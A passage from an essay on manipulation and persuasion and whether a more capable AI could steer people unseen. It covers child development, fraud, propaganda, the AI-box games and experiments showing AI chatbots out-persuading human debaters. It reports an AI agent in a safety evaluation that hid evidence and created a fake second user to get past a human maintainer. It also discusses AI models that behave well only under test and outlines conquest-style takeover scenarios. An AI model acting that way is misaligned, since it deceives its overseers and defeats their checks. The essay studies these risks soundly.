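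A cry carries little information about what is wrong. In 2023 Marguerite Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues published an analysis of more than 39,000 cries from 24 babies. Neither trained listeners nor a computer program could reliably tell from the sound whether a baby was hungry, uncomfortable or lonely, though the cries did reveal which baby was crying. Parents work out the cause from the time of the last feed, or by trying things until the crying stops.

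Crying may sometimes affect whether a baby survives. Marten deVries rated the temperaments of Masai babies in Kenya during a drought in the 1970s and later traced 13 of them. Five of the seven he had rated easy had died, but only one of the six he had rated difficult. The group is far too small to prove anything, though the result fits the idea that babies who complain get fed. But crying is also a common trigger for exhausted adults to shake a baby.

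A baby can make its mother come, but she knows who is calling her, and she then decides what to do. This is control only in a loose sense, because the baby has no say in where the family lives, when it sees a doctor or what language it will speak.

### Why children ask for more than parents want to give

A mother and her child may have reason to manipulate each other, even though both do better if the child thrives. The biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1974 that their interests differ slightly because care given to one child is care that its brothers and sisters, including those not yet born, will not get.

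Let B be how much a little more care raises a child's chance of surviving to have children, and C how much it lowers a sibling's. A mother shares half her genes with each child, so selection favours her giving more care as long as ½B > ½C, or B > C. The child has all of its own genes but shares only half of them, on average, with a full sibling, so selection favours the child demanding more care as long as B > ½C.

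Suppose that each extra month of breastfeeding costs a future sibling 4 percentage points of survival. The nursing child gains 8 points from the extra month when it is a year old, and this benefit halves every six months. (The numbers are invented.)

| Child's age | Benefit (B) | Cost (C) | Mother's balance (½B − ½C) | Child's balance (B − ½C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 4 | +2 | +6 |
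| 18 months | 4 | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| 21 months | 2.8 | 4 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 24 months | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 30 months | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −1 |

Mother and child both gain from continued nursing up to 18 months, and both gain from stopping after 24 months. Between those ages, the mother does better if she weans the child, and the child does better if it persuades her not to. If the next baby will have a different father, the two children share only a quarter of their genes, and the child gains from continued nursing until 30 months.

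Trivers noted that a small child can't take milk from its mother by force, so he expected it to use psychological tactics. It knows better than its mother how hungry it is, so it can exaggerate its hunger, and it can act younger than it is. Mothers who are fooled too often leave fewer descendants, so mothers should evolve to discount some of these signals, as in the contests between signallers and receivers that Krebs and Dawkins described. Trivers thought parents would manipulate their children too, for instance by teaching them to be more generous to their siblings than is in their own interest.

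Richard Alexander objected, also in 1974, that parents must win in the end, because a greedy child will have greedy children of its own. Later mathematical models showed that genes for greed can spread anyway, if what the child gains outweighs what it loses as a parent.

The best example of covert influence here comes from the fetus, which has no intelligence. In 1993 David Haig applied Trivers's argument to pregnancy. Hormones from the placenta, which grows mainly from the embryo, make the mother's body respond less to insulin, so that more sugar stays in her blood for the fetus. Her body compensates by making more insulin. If it can't make enough, she develops diabetes. Haig's interpretation is still open to argument, but the hormones do have a powerful effect on her that she can't feel. Doctors detect the diabetes with a blood test.

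### Would a motherly AI still manipulate people?

Hinton's proposal faces a problem under Trivers's arithmetic, which gives a mother's concern for her child a weight of one half because the child carries half her genes. An AI shares no genes with anyone, so its concern for people has no weight unless engineers supply one. Hinton accepts this. He says evolution produced this concern in mothers and people would have to produce it in machines, though he told Egan that he didn't know how.

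Care does not always require shared genes, since people adopt children and reed warblers feed cuckoos. But adoptive parents have brains that evolved for raising their own young. The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that a computer could have anything equivalent, because maternal feeling depends on human chemistry and physiology. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, summarises his view that machines could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how they behave when their incentives change. The worry about incentives seems stronger than the one about chemistry. A machine might respond reliably to human distress without hormones, but people would have trouble telling it from one that had only learned to look concerned.

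Even if the proposal worked, people would have reason to worry about hidden influence. Good mothers often manipulate their children. Gail Heyman and colleagues asked parents in 2013 whether they ever lied to their children to make them behave, and 84% in the United States and 98% in China said yes. A common lie was a threat to leave without the child. These parents presumably loved their children, and they lied partly because it was quicker than explaining.

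An AI that cared about people the way parents do might therefore steer them covertly for their own good. BetaKit reported that one of Hinton's slides in Toronto described such an AI as wanting humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential", which the AI would presumably also define. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected the proposal in 2025 and called for AI that "preserves human dignity and human agency". Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, preferred to aim for collaboration between humans and AI. Li's objection matters most here, because people lose some agency when a well-meaning AI secretly arranges their choices, even if every choice turns out well.

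### What a three-year-old misses

The child in Hinton's other comparison can see the candy. She knows who is offering it and roughly what she must do to get it, but she has more trouble understanding why the adult is offering it.

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and whose mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out. They asked the children where the boy would look for it. Most three-year-olds say he will look where the chocolate is now, while most five-year-olds correctly say he will look where he left it. Henry Wellman and colleagues found the same change with age when they pooled 178 studies in 2001. Some experiments that track babies' gaze suggest that much younger children understand more than they can say, but other laboratories have struggled to repeat them. A child who can't yet explain that someone else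 has a false belief will find it hard to suspect that an adult wants to deceive her.

Small children also put a lot of trust in speech. In a 2010 study by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, an adult repeatedly told three-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another, and the children kept believing her. When the adult marked the wrong place with an arrow and said nothing, other three-year-olds soon learned to look elsewhere.

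Kimberly Vanderbilt and colleagues (2011) had 90 children watch some people give helpful advice and others play tricks, then get advice from both. The three-year-olds trusted everyone. The four-year-olds could tell the helpers from the tricksters, but only the five-year-olds reliably preferred the helpers' advice.

Joan Peskin's 1992 experiment comes closest to testing whether noticing helps. A mean puppet always took whichever sticker the child said she wanted most. Three-year-olds kept naming their favourite and losing it, though they could hardly have missed what the puppet was doing. Most five-year-olds learned to name a different sticker.

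Children take longer still to learn to allow for selfish motives. In 2005, Candice Mills and Frank Keil told children stories in which characters made claims that suited their own interests. Seven- and eight-year-olds discounted the claims, but children of about five did not, and if anything believed them more. Advertising is even harder for children to understand. Owen Carter and colleagues (2011) questioned Australian schoolchildren about television advertisements and found that about 90% of those aged 11 or 12 knew that advertisements are meant to sell something, but only 40% understood that they are also meant to change what viewers think of the product.

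These results suggest that children learn to recognise a lie, a liar, a selfish motive and a sales pitch at different ages, rather than acquiring a single ability to see through people. Even when they recognise a trick, they don't always know what to do about it.

### The eight-year-old with a company

In a 2021 essay on why it might be hard to make AI systems do what people want, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company from their parents. The child has no adult they can trust and must hire someone to run the company, look after their money and bring them up. They can choose only by interview or a trial of the work, without seeing CVs or calling former employers.

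Cotra divides the applicants into saints, who want to help you; sycophants, who want you to be pleased with them in the short run, even if it harms you later; and schemers, who want your money and power for themselves. All three can be charming for an afternoon. If you ask about their plans for the company, you won't understand the answers well enough to judge them, and the schemers can work out what an eight-year-old would like to hear.

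Unlike the three-year-old, this child knows that some applicants are crooks, but she doesn't know which ones. A trial would help only if the applicants behaved the same way afterwards. An AI that recognises a test could likewise behave well until it is over. Hinton raised this problem in Tenerife, and Magdaleno reports that he called it the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

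The sycophants may be the bigger danger, because they don't need to plan anything. An eight-year-old who hires whoever pleases her most selects for people who are good at pleasing her. A developer that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings similarly risks selecting for one that is good at pleasing them.

Cotra makes the child's task about as hard as it could be. Developers can test an AI thousands of times, compare versions and try to examine its inner workings, none of which an eight-year-old can do to a job applicant. The child could also give each applicant a small job first, or ask them to find fault with one another's plans, so that she only had to check simple facts. She could also put off hiring anyone, though that would be difficult if another child had already hired someone and was getting richer.

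### Are adults to an AI as toddlers are to adults?

Much of an adult's power over a toddler comes from physical strength and control of resources rather than intelligence. Adults buy the candy, lock the front door and can carry the child out of the shop. Even with these advantages, a parent can struggle to get shoes on a three-year-old who doesn't want them, because understanding someone doesn't guarantee control over them. An AI that can only talk would have fewer advantages than a parent, at least until people gave it money and machinery to run.

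Unlike toddlers, adults can also protect themselves by writing things down, comparing notes, checking a stranger's reputation and suing. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related point, though not about toddlers, on a panel with Hinton in Tenerife on 19 October 2026. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that he said science, responsible journalism and democracy are strong because they have ways to question and correct claims. Hinton told the same panel that humans may never grasp some of what AI comes to understand, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. He added that people had better believe a far superior AI when it says something is true.

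They disagree about whether checking will still work when nobody is clever enough to do it. Pinker's view has a good deal of support, because people often catch liars who know more than they do. A patient can't assess a surgeon's technique, but a hospital can count how many of the surgeon's patients die. Counting results doesn't require understanding the method, but it does require records that nobody has falsified and second opinions from people who really are separate.

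An AI can interfere with both. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in November, described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer blocked it, Field reports, the agent hid evidence of its actions and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported the request. The maintainer seemed to have another person's opinion to go on, but it came from the same source. The institute did find out, so outsiders detected the deception in this case.

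Toddlers are safe mostly because other adults protect them. A stranger who tries to lure a toddler with sweets usually fails because a parent is watching, and the parent understands strangers as well as the stranger understands toddlers. Hinton expects something similar with AI, and told Zhao that it would take other "AI mothers" to control a rogue one. People would then have to choose those guardians, which would put them back in the position of Cotra's eight-year-old.

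The comparison may also mislead about what adults are missing. A three-year-old has barely begun to understand deception. Adults understand it well, and can suspect an AI of deceiving them without knowing how, then refuse to do what it asks. Perhaps adults have no similar gap in their understanding, and a cleverer persuader would just be better at familiar tricks. That could still be enough to manipulate them. Everyone who plays chess against a modern computer knows the rules and knows that the machine is playing to win, but they still lose. Unlike a chess player, though, who has to make a move, a person can walk away from a persuader.

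Children generally work out the truth about Father Christmas at around seven or eight, when they have caught up enough with their parents to notice that the story doesn't make sense. Adults would not catch up in this way with an AI that kept improving.

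## Human persuaders: the AI-box games, confidence tricks and propaganda

Human persuaders usually aren't much more intelligent than the people they try to persuade, so human persuasion can't show what a large capability gap would add. It does set a lower limit, because a more capable AI with the same access to people could presumably do whatever human persuaders have done. That limit depends heavily on the setting. One financier deceived thousands of investors for decades, while American election campaigns spend billions of dollars and change hardly anyone's vote.

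### The AI-box games

An AI box is a proposed safety measure in which the builders of a powerful AI would keep it on a sealed computer and let it communicate only by text until they were convinced it was safe. In the early 2000s, people often suggested this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. When he objected that a superintelligence would persuade them to let it out, they said they could refuse. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI to test whether they would.

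In the game, the AI player and a "gatekeeper" type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper wins by not releasing the AI. He can answer with logic, nonsense or a flat refusal, and he can break character, but he has to keep talking and can't consult friends. The AI player can lie and invent whatever the story needs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and within the game the cure is real. But the AI player can't offer bribes or make threats outside the game, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. Afterwards, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more.

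Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules down after the first two games, which had only the secrecy rule and the two-hour minimum. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both let him out, though he would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had refused.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who gave in wrote later that he had not cared about the money and had wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. The gatekeeper still favoured boxing AI systems where it made sense, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

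Other people also played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two victories in 2013 after an earlier loss as the AI. Tuxedage won one as the gatekeeper, when the AI player conceded. In the other, the gatekeeper, SoundLogic, released the AI, and a third person who read the transcript confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI. One lasted two and a half hours, and its gatekeeper had agreed to pay $750 if he gave in. Tuxedage won two more games by the end of the year. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) reported another win as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes an unannounced game between two people who lived together. Unlike the doubters Yudkowsky wanted to play, that gatekeeper was already certain that a real superintelligence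 could escape.

| Player of the AI | Gatekeeper released the AI | Gatekeeper held out |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, later games for more money | 1 | 2 |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 3 | 3 |
| pinkgothic, 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| The gatekeeper's housemate | 1 | 0 |

The AI got out in eight of these 13 games, but this doesn't establish its overall success rate, because players choose whether to report a game and a win makes a better story. Tuxedage thought people had played a great many games and the AI had won very few. A commenter on Tuxedage's report, however, recalled a series in which every gatekeeper gave in except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who considered AI immoral. He called his memory extremely fallible and wondered whether the person who reported the series had made it up.

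Yudkowsky gave two reasons for secrecy in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list post of July 2002. He expected people who read the transcripts to decide that they would not have been convinced, and he didn't want anyone else to have "the human root password", a joke about the password that gives full control of a computer. The first reason is fair, since a player facing a different gatekeeper might have argued differently. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't judge how hard the gatekeepers tried. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the same discussion, suggested interviewing each gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how committed he was. Another participant, Michael Wiik, asked what the games would prove if the AI player lied about following the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper had the final say on that and had to announce the result himself.

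The games suggest at least that some people can give in to an ordinary human within a few hours, even when they know exactly what the other player wants and have resolved to refuse. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games had no control group, unlike recent studies that test AI systems against debaters and canvassers, such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

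It is also hard to say how a real guard would behave. A gatekeeper with money at stake has a reason to refuse even if he comes to think that releasing the AI would be right in the story. Without the money, he can act on what he believes within the story, which may be closer to real life, though a real guard would have far more to lose than $750.

SoundLogic's change of mind may not have lasted. When a commenter asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision, someone who seems to be SoundLogic replied that, after a fair bit of thought, they did not, and described having gone through a "phase". With a real AI, a temporary change of mind would be enough, because the guard could not undo the release a week later.

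The games provide no evidence about unnoticed influence, because every gatekeeper knew the AI player's aim before the first message. A gatekeeper might still have missed how the AI player was influencing him, but the secrecy rule keeps everyone else from finding out whether that happened.

The rules also remove the usual protection of a second opinion. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, another user passed on a colleague's comparison with prisoners. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because a guard they persuaded would still have to get them past other staff.

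### A fraud that lasted for decades

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, told his clients that he bought shares in large companies and used options to limit the losses. His returns were never spectacular, but they hardly ever dipped. In fact, he bought nothing for them. His staff looked up past share prices, worked out which trades would have produced the return he wanted, and printed statements showing those trades. When clients asked for money, he paid them with other clients' deposits.

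This went on from at least the early 1990s, and probably from much earlier, until December 2008. By the end, the statements showed about $65 billion. Clients had actually put in and lost less than a third of that.

Madoff's clients knew who was persuading them and that he wanted to manage their savings. They didn't know that the trades were imaginary, that the statements were forged, or that their withdrawals were paid with other clients' money. Given what they could see, trusting him was fairly reasonable. He had an excellent reputation, their friends recommended him, and he paid promptly. Many of them were experienced investors, but Madoff didn't need to be cleverer than they were, because he controlled the records they would have used to check on him.

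An outsider saw through the scheme years before it collapsed. Harry Markopolos, an analyst in Boston whose employer wanted to match Madoff's returns, concluded that Madoff's stated strategy could not produce them. Among other things, Madoff would have needed more options than existed on the exchange where he claimed to trade. Markopolos first wrote to the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, in 2000, and sent it a much longer warning in 2005.

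The regulator did investigate Madoff, but its inspector general found in 2009 that investigators had never checked his trades with an independent party. Madoff told the inspector general that he had given investigators his account number at the clearing house, which keeps the record of who owns which shares, and had expected them to catch him the following Monday. But they didn't follow it up. The fraud ended because the financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion that he didn't have. He confessed to his sons, who reported him.

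So detection by others is not enough if nobody acts on it. Markopolos had done the difficult part by detecting the fraud, and only a routine enquiry remained. He could detect it only because Madoff's figures were implausibly good. A fraudster who reported a few bad years would have been harder to catch, but might also have attracted fewer clients.

### Nazi propaganda

The measured effects of propaganda vary widely, even in Nazi Germany, the usual example of propaganda that worked. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) compared election results in places where Hitler spoke with results in similar places where he didn't, across five national elections before the dictatorship. They found that the speeches made almost no difference, except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed a short and very one-sided campaign.

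Radio had more effect, but the direction depended on who controlled it. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared parts of Germany that had good radio reception with parts that had poor reception. While the democratic government controlled political broadcasting, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. Once Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and his supporters took over broadcasting, radio helped the Nazis. Later broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in districts with a long history of antisemitism, but backfired in districts without that history.

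The largest and longest-lasting effects appeared in people who grew up under the regime. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than 50 years after the war. Germans who had been children under the Nazis were two to three times as likely to hold extreme antisemitic views as the population as a whole. Again, the effect was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914.

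These children heard the same message at school, in the Hitler Youth, on the radio and in the cinema for up to twelve years, and the state imprisoned people who contradicted it. Nobody can separate the effects of persuasion from those of fear. The regime openly tried to influence people, and had a Ministry of Public Enlightenment and Propaganda. But a man of seventy who had absorbed these views as a boy would probably have regarded them as his own. Comparing age groups exposed an influence that interviewing him might not have.

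### Election campaigns

Modern campaigners have far less control over what people hear. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on how American campaigns affect people's choice of candidate, and added nine of their own with the campaign group Working America. The average effect was zero in both sets, and that is their best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choices in a general election.

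Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Campaigns could win people over long before an election, but the effect had faded by polling day. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding people who might change their minds. Working America found such people by running small experiments early and seeing which voters responded. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman wrote that in one state this method gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition.

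That second exception matters more for AI than the average does. Experienced campaigners couldn't tell who was persuadable until they ran experiments. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could run such experiments continuously, without paying canvassers.

An election is also a hard test for a persuader because most voters already know which party they prefer and hear from both sides. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Few of those people had heard years of argument about the subject, and nobody visited the next day to argue the opposite.

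### Mercier's case for vigilance

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses results like these in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) to argue that people are much less gullible than most of us think. Applying Krebs and Dawkins's reasoning to human speech, he argues that people would have stopped listening to one another long ago if they had no way of filtering what they hear. In what Mercier calls "open vigilance", people compare a claim with what they already believe, assess the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and what he stands to gain.

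On this account, a tired or distracted person falls back on what he already thought rather than believing everything he is told. Mercier therefore expects hidden influence to be weak, and the most famous example of it was bogus. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have sold more popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to see. Other people failed to repeat the result, and Vicary later admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything. Claims about "brainwashing" were also exaggerated. Chinese and North Korean captors spent months trying to convert American prisoners during the Korean War, but only 21 of several thousand refused to go home.

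Mercier also thinks people hold many false beliefs that have little effect on what they do. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was the centre of a child-abuse ring run by leading Democrats. Many people said they believed it. Although one man went there with a rifle, others only left the restaurant one-star reviews.

Cults are the obvious counterexample to Mercier's view. In 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at his settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. Armed guards surrounded them and about a third were children, so this was partly murder, but many of the adults had given up their homes and savings to follow him there. But the sociologist Eileen Barker's research on the Unification Church supports Mercier. She studied about a thousand people who attended its residential workshops near London in 1979. Around nine in ten didn't join, and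 most of those who did left within two years.

Both things can be true, because most people resist and a few change completely. A preacher with a few hundred listeners may gain a handful of converts. If a chatbot had 500 million users and took over the lives of one in ten thousand, that would be 50,000 people, and an experiment on a thousand people would probably miss the effect.

Fraud losses support the same conclusion. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Mercier can answer that most people delete scam emails. The computer scientist Cormac Herley (2012) explained why so many of those emails tell an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune. Sending a million of them costs almost nothing, but each reply means weeks of work, so the fraudster uses an absurd story to drive away everyone who is unlikely to pay. If an AI could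 do that work cheaply, fraudsters could tell a more believable story and pursue many more victims. Most people may seem immune partly because defrauding them has not been worth the work.

Slow cultural change is harder for Mercier to explain away. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996, and about 70% did by 2021. Some of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones, but many adults changed their minds. No single advertisement or conversation caused this, and a study of any one of them might well have found no effect. Mercier could reasonably say that people had good reasons to change, such as getting to know gay friends and relatives. That would make it persuasion rather than manipulation, but it would still show that many influences too small to measure can add up.

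People are also poor at noticing that their opinions have changed. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked high-school students for their views on bussing children to other districts to integrate schools. They later put the students in discussion groups, each with a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's view. The students' opinions shifted. When asked to recall their original views, they gave answers close to their new ones, even though the researchers had warned that they would check the answers. Most did not think the discussion had changed their minds.

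So Mercier is probably right about most messages from strangers whom people have no reason to trust. His argument is less reassuring about a source that people consult every day and have found reliable. Open vigilance depends on signs of competence and good intentions, and Madoff's clients saw plenty of both. An AI system could show real competence by giving good answers for years, but people would have no easy way to check its intentions.

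### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a different lesson from history in a 2020 essay on how an AI might take power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, with a few thousand men at most, seized ports that gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean trade.

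Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors' advantages in weapons and experience were fairly small, and that they won by exploiting local divisions. Most of the army that took the Aztec capital came from peoples who hated the Aztecs, and Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Smallpox also did much of the damage in the Americas, but it didn't help Afonso, whose opponents already lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese.

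If Kokotajlo is right, an AI would not need to be vastly more capable than people to take a great deal from them, particularly if it could play them against one another. But people did notice the conquistadors. The people of Tlaxcala, who became Cortés's most important allies, first fought him, then joined him because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs. They knew what he was asking them to do but could not have known that Spain would rule them for the next three hundred years.

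## AI against expert human persuaders

In typed conversations, AI systems have been more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and others at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, describes four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants over 18,978 conversations. The AI beat every group of human persuaders, apparently because it can write more text, and faster, than people can type. It won by arguing openly, so the experiments are much better evidence of how strong AI influence can be than of whether people would notice it.

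### Debaters, canvassers and a charity

The first three experiments tested opinions on British policies. Participants rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

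The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, competed against 132 ordinary online workers and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also faced 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

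| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row comes from a slightly different analysis, in which the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

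The AI's lead of four or five points affected which side people ended up on. Among participants who had opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. No individual in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI. The strongest, a coached debater, scored an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

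In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from the firm AppcoUK and one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to persuade participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to the AI, so the AI raised more than three times as much extra money. However, the canvassers could not use their voices or faces, which presumably matter a good deal on a doorstep. The researchers warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to speech, or to human persuaders whom people already know and trust.

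Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 to keep or give away, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect. Two points is still a fair amount to remain after a fifteen-minute conversation. The experiments can't show whether regular conversations would add up to a larger effect.

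### Speed rather than insight

The researchers then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind. The tool could also show them what the AI would have said at any point in an old transcript. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

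Limiting the AI worked much better. Normally, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

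This is good evidence that the AI won by saying more, though it doesn't show why that works. More claims give each listener a better chance of hearing the one that matters to them, but a long list may also just look like a strong case. The handicap changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People may find it harder to think of objections when a long reply appears all at once.

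The result bears on the first premise of the argument about superintelligence, that a more capable system would predict people's responses better than people do. The AI didn't need that ability to win. At human speed it was no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that it had no special insight into the person it was talking to. But the researchers had told it to persuade by providing information, so they weren't testing how well it could read people. Matching champion debaters at human speed is also impressive, since speed was the AI's main advantage.

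### What makes a model more persuasive

A larger study had already linked AI's persuasiveness to the volume of facts it presents. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and knowledge of each person.

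Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an AI's arguments to each individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point of persuasion on average. They tried this in several ways, including giving models the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. The model's instructions mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which resembles the doorstep conversations that reduced prejudice in Miami.

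Extra training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. It is also a small example of selection having unplanned effects. The replies were chosen only for their predicted persuasiveness, but in the freely available models they ended up with slightly more claims and slightly more mistakes.

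The more persuasive models were often less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of saying more. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it said more false things without becoming more persuasive.

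Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* could see that someone was arguing with them, but they were poor at spotting which claims were false. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims also left them feeling that they had learned a lot, just as true ones did.

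### Is there a ceiling?

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before it became superhuman in general intelligence. If "superhuman" means better than the best human persuaders, the experiments with typed conversations largely support his prediction, at least for strangers discussing policy. Stronger definitions require an AI that can convince most people of almost anything, and no result in these experiments comes close. Even on issues the debaters had picked because they were easy to argue, about half of the opponents stayed unconvinced.

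Early research suggested that persuasiveness would soon level off as models grew. In 2024 Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models write short political messages and tested the messages on about 26,000 Americans. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly, and the largest models did barely better than much smaller ones. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and keeping to the subject, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

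Those were single messages from models that are now old. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that conversations were at least 40% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. They also found that persuasiveness kept rising with the amount of computation used in training, but slowly. If a developer multiplies the computation by k, their fitted line predicts

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(k) points.

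Each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points. The average effect in the study was 9.4 points, so doubling it through size alone would take roughly 800,000 times as much computation, if the trend held that far. Yet two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A gain that large through size alone would take about 160 times the computation. The early study's finding that size brings diminishing returns therefore holds, but developers have faster ways to make a model persuasive.

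If the AI persuades by giving information, it may also be limited by how much people can read. Going from 12 claims to 37 made the AI about four points more persuasive. If tripling the number again had the same effect, the next four points would take more than 110 claims, or one every seven or eight seconds for the whole conversation, and most people would stop reading. An AI that knew which three facts would change a particular person's mind could avoid this limit. The small benefit from personal information suggests that the models of early 2025 did not know this, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system could work out.

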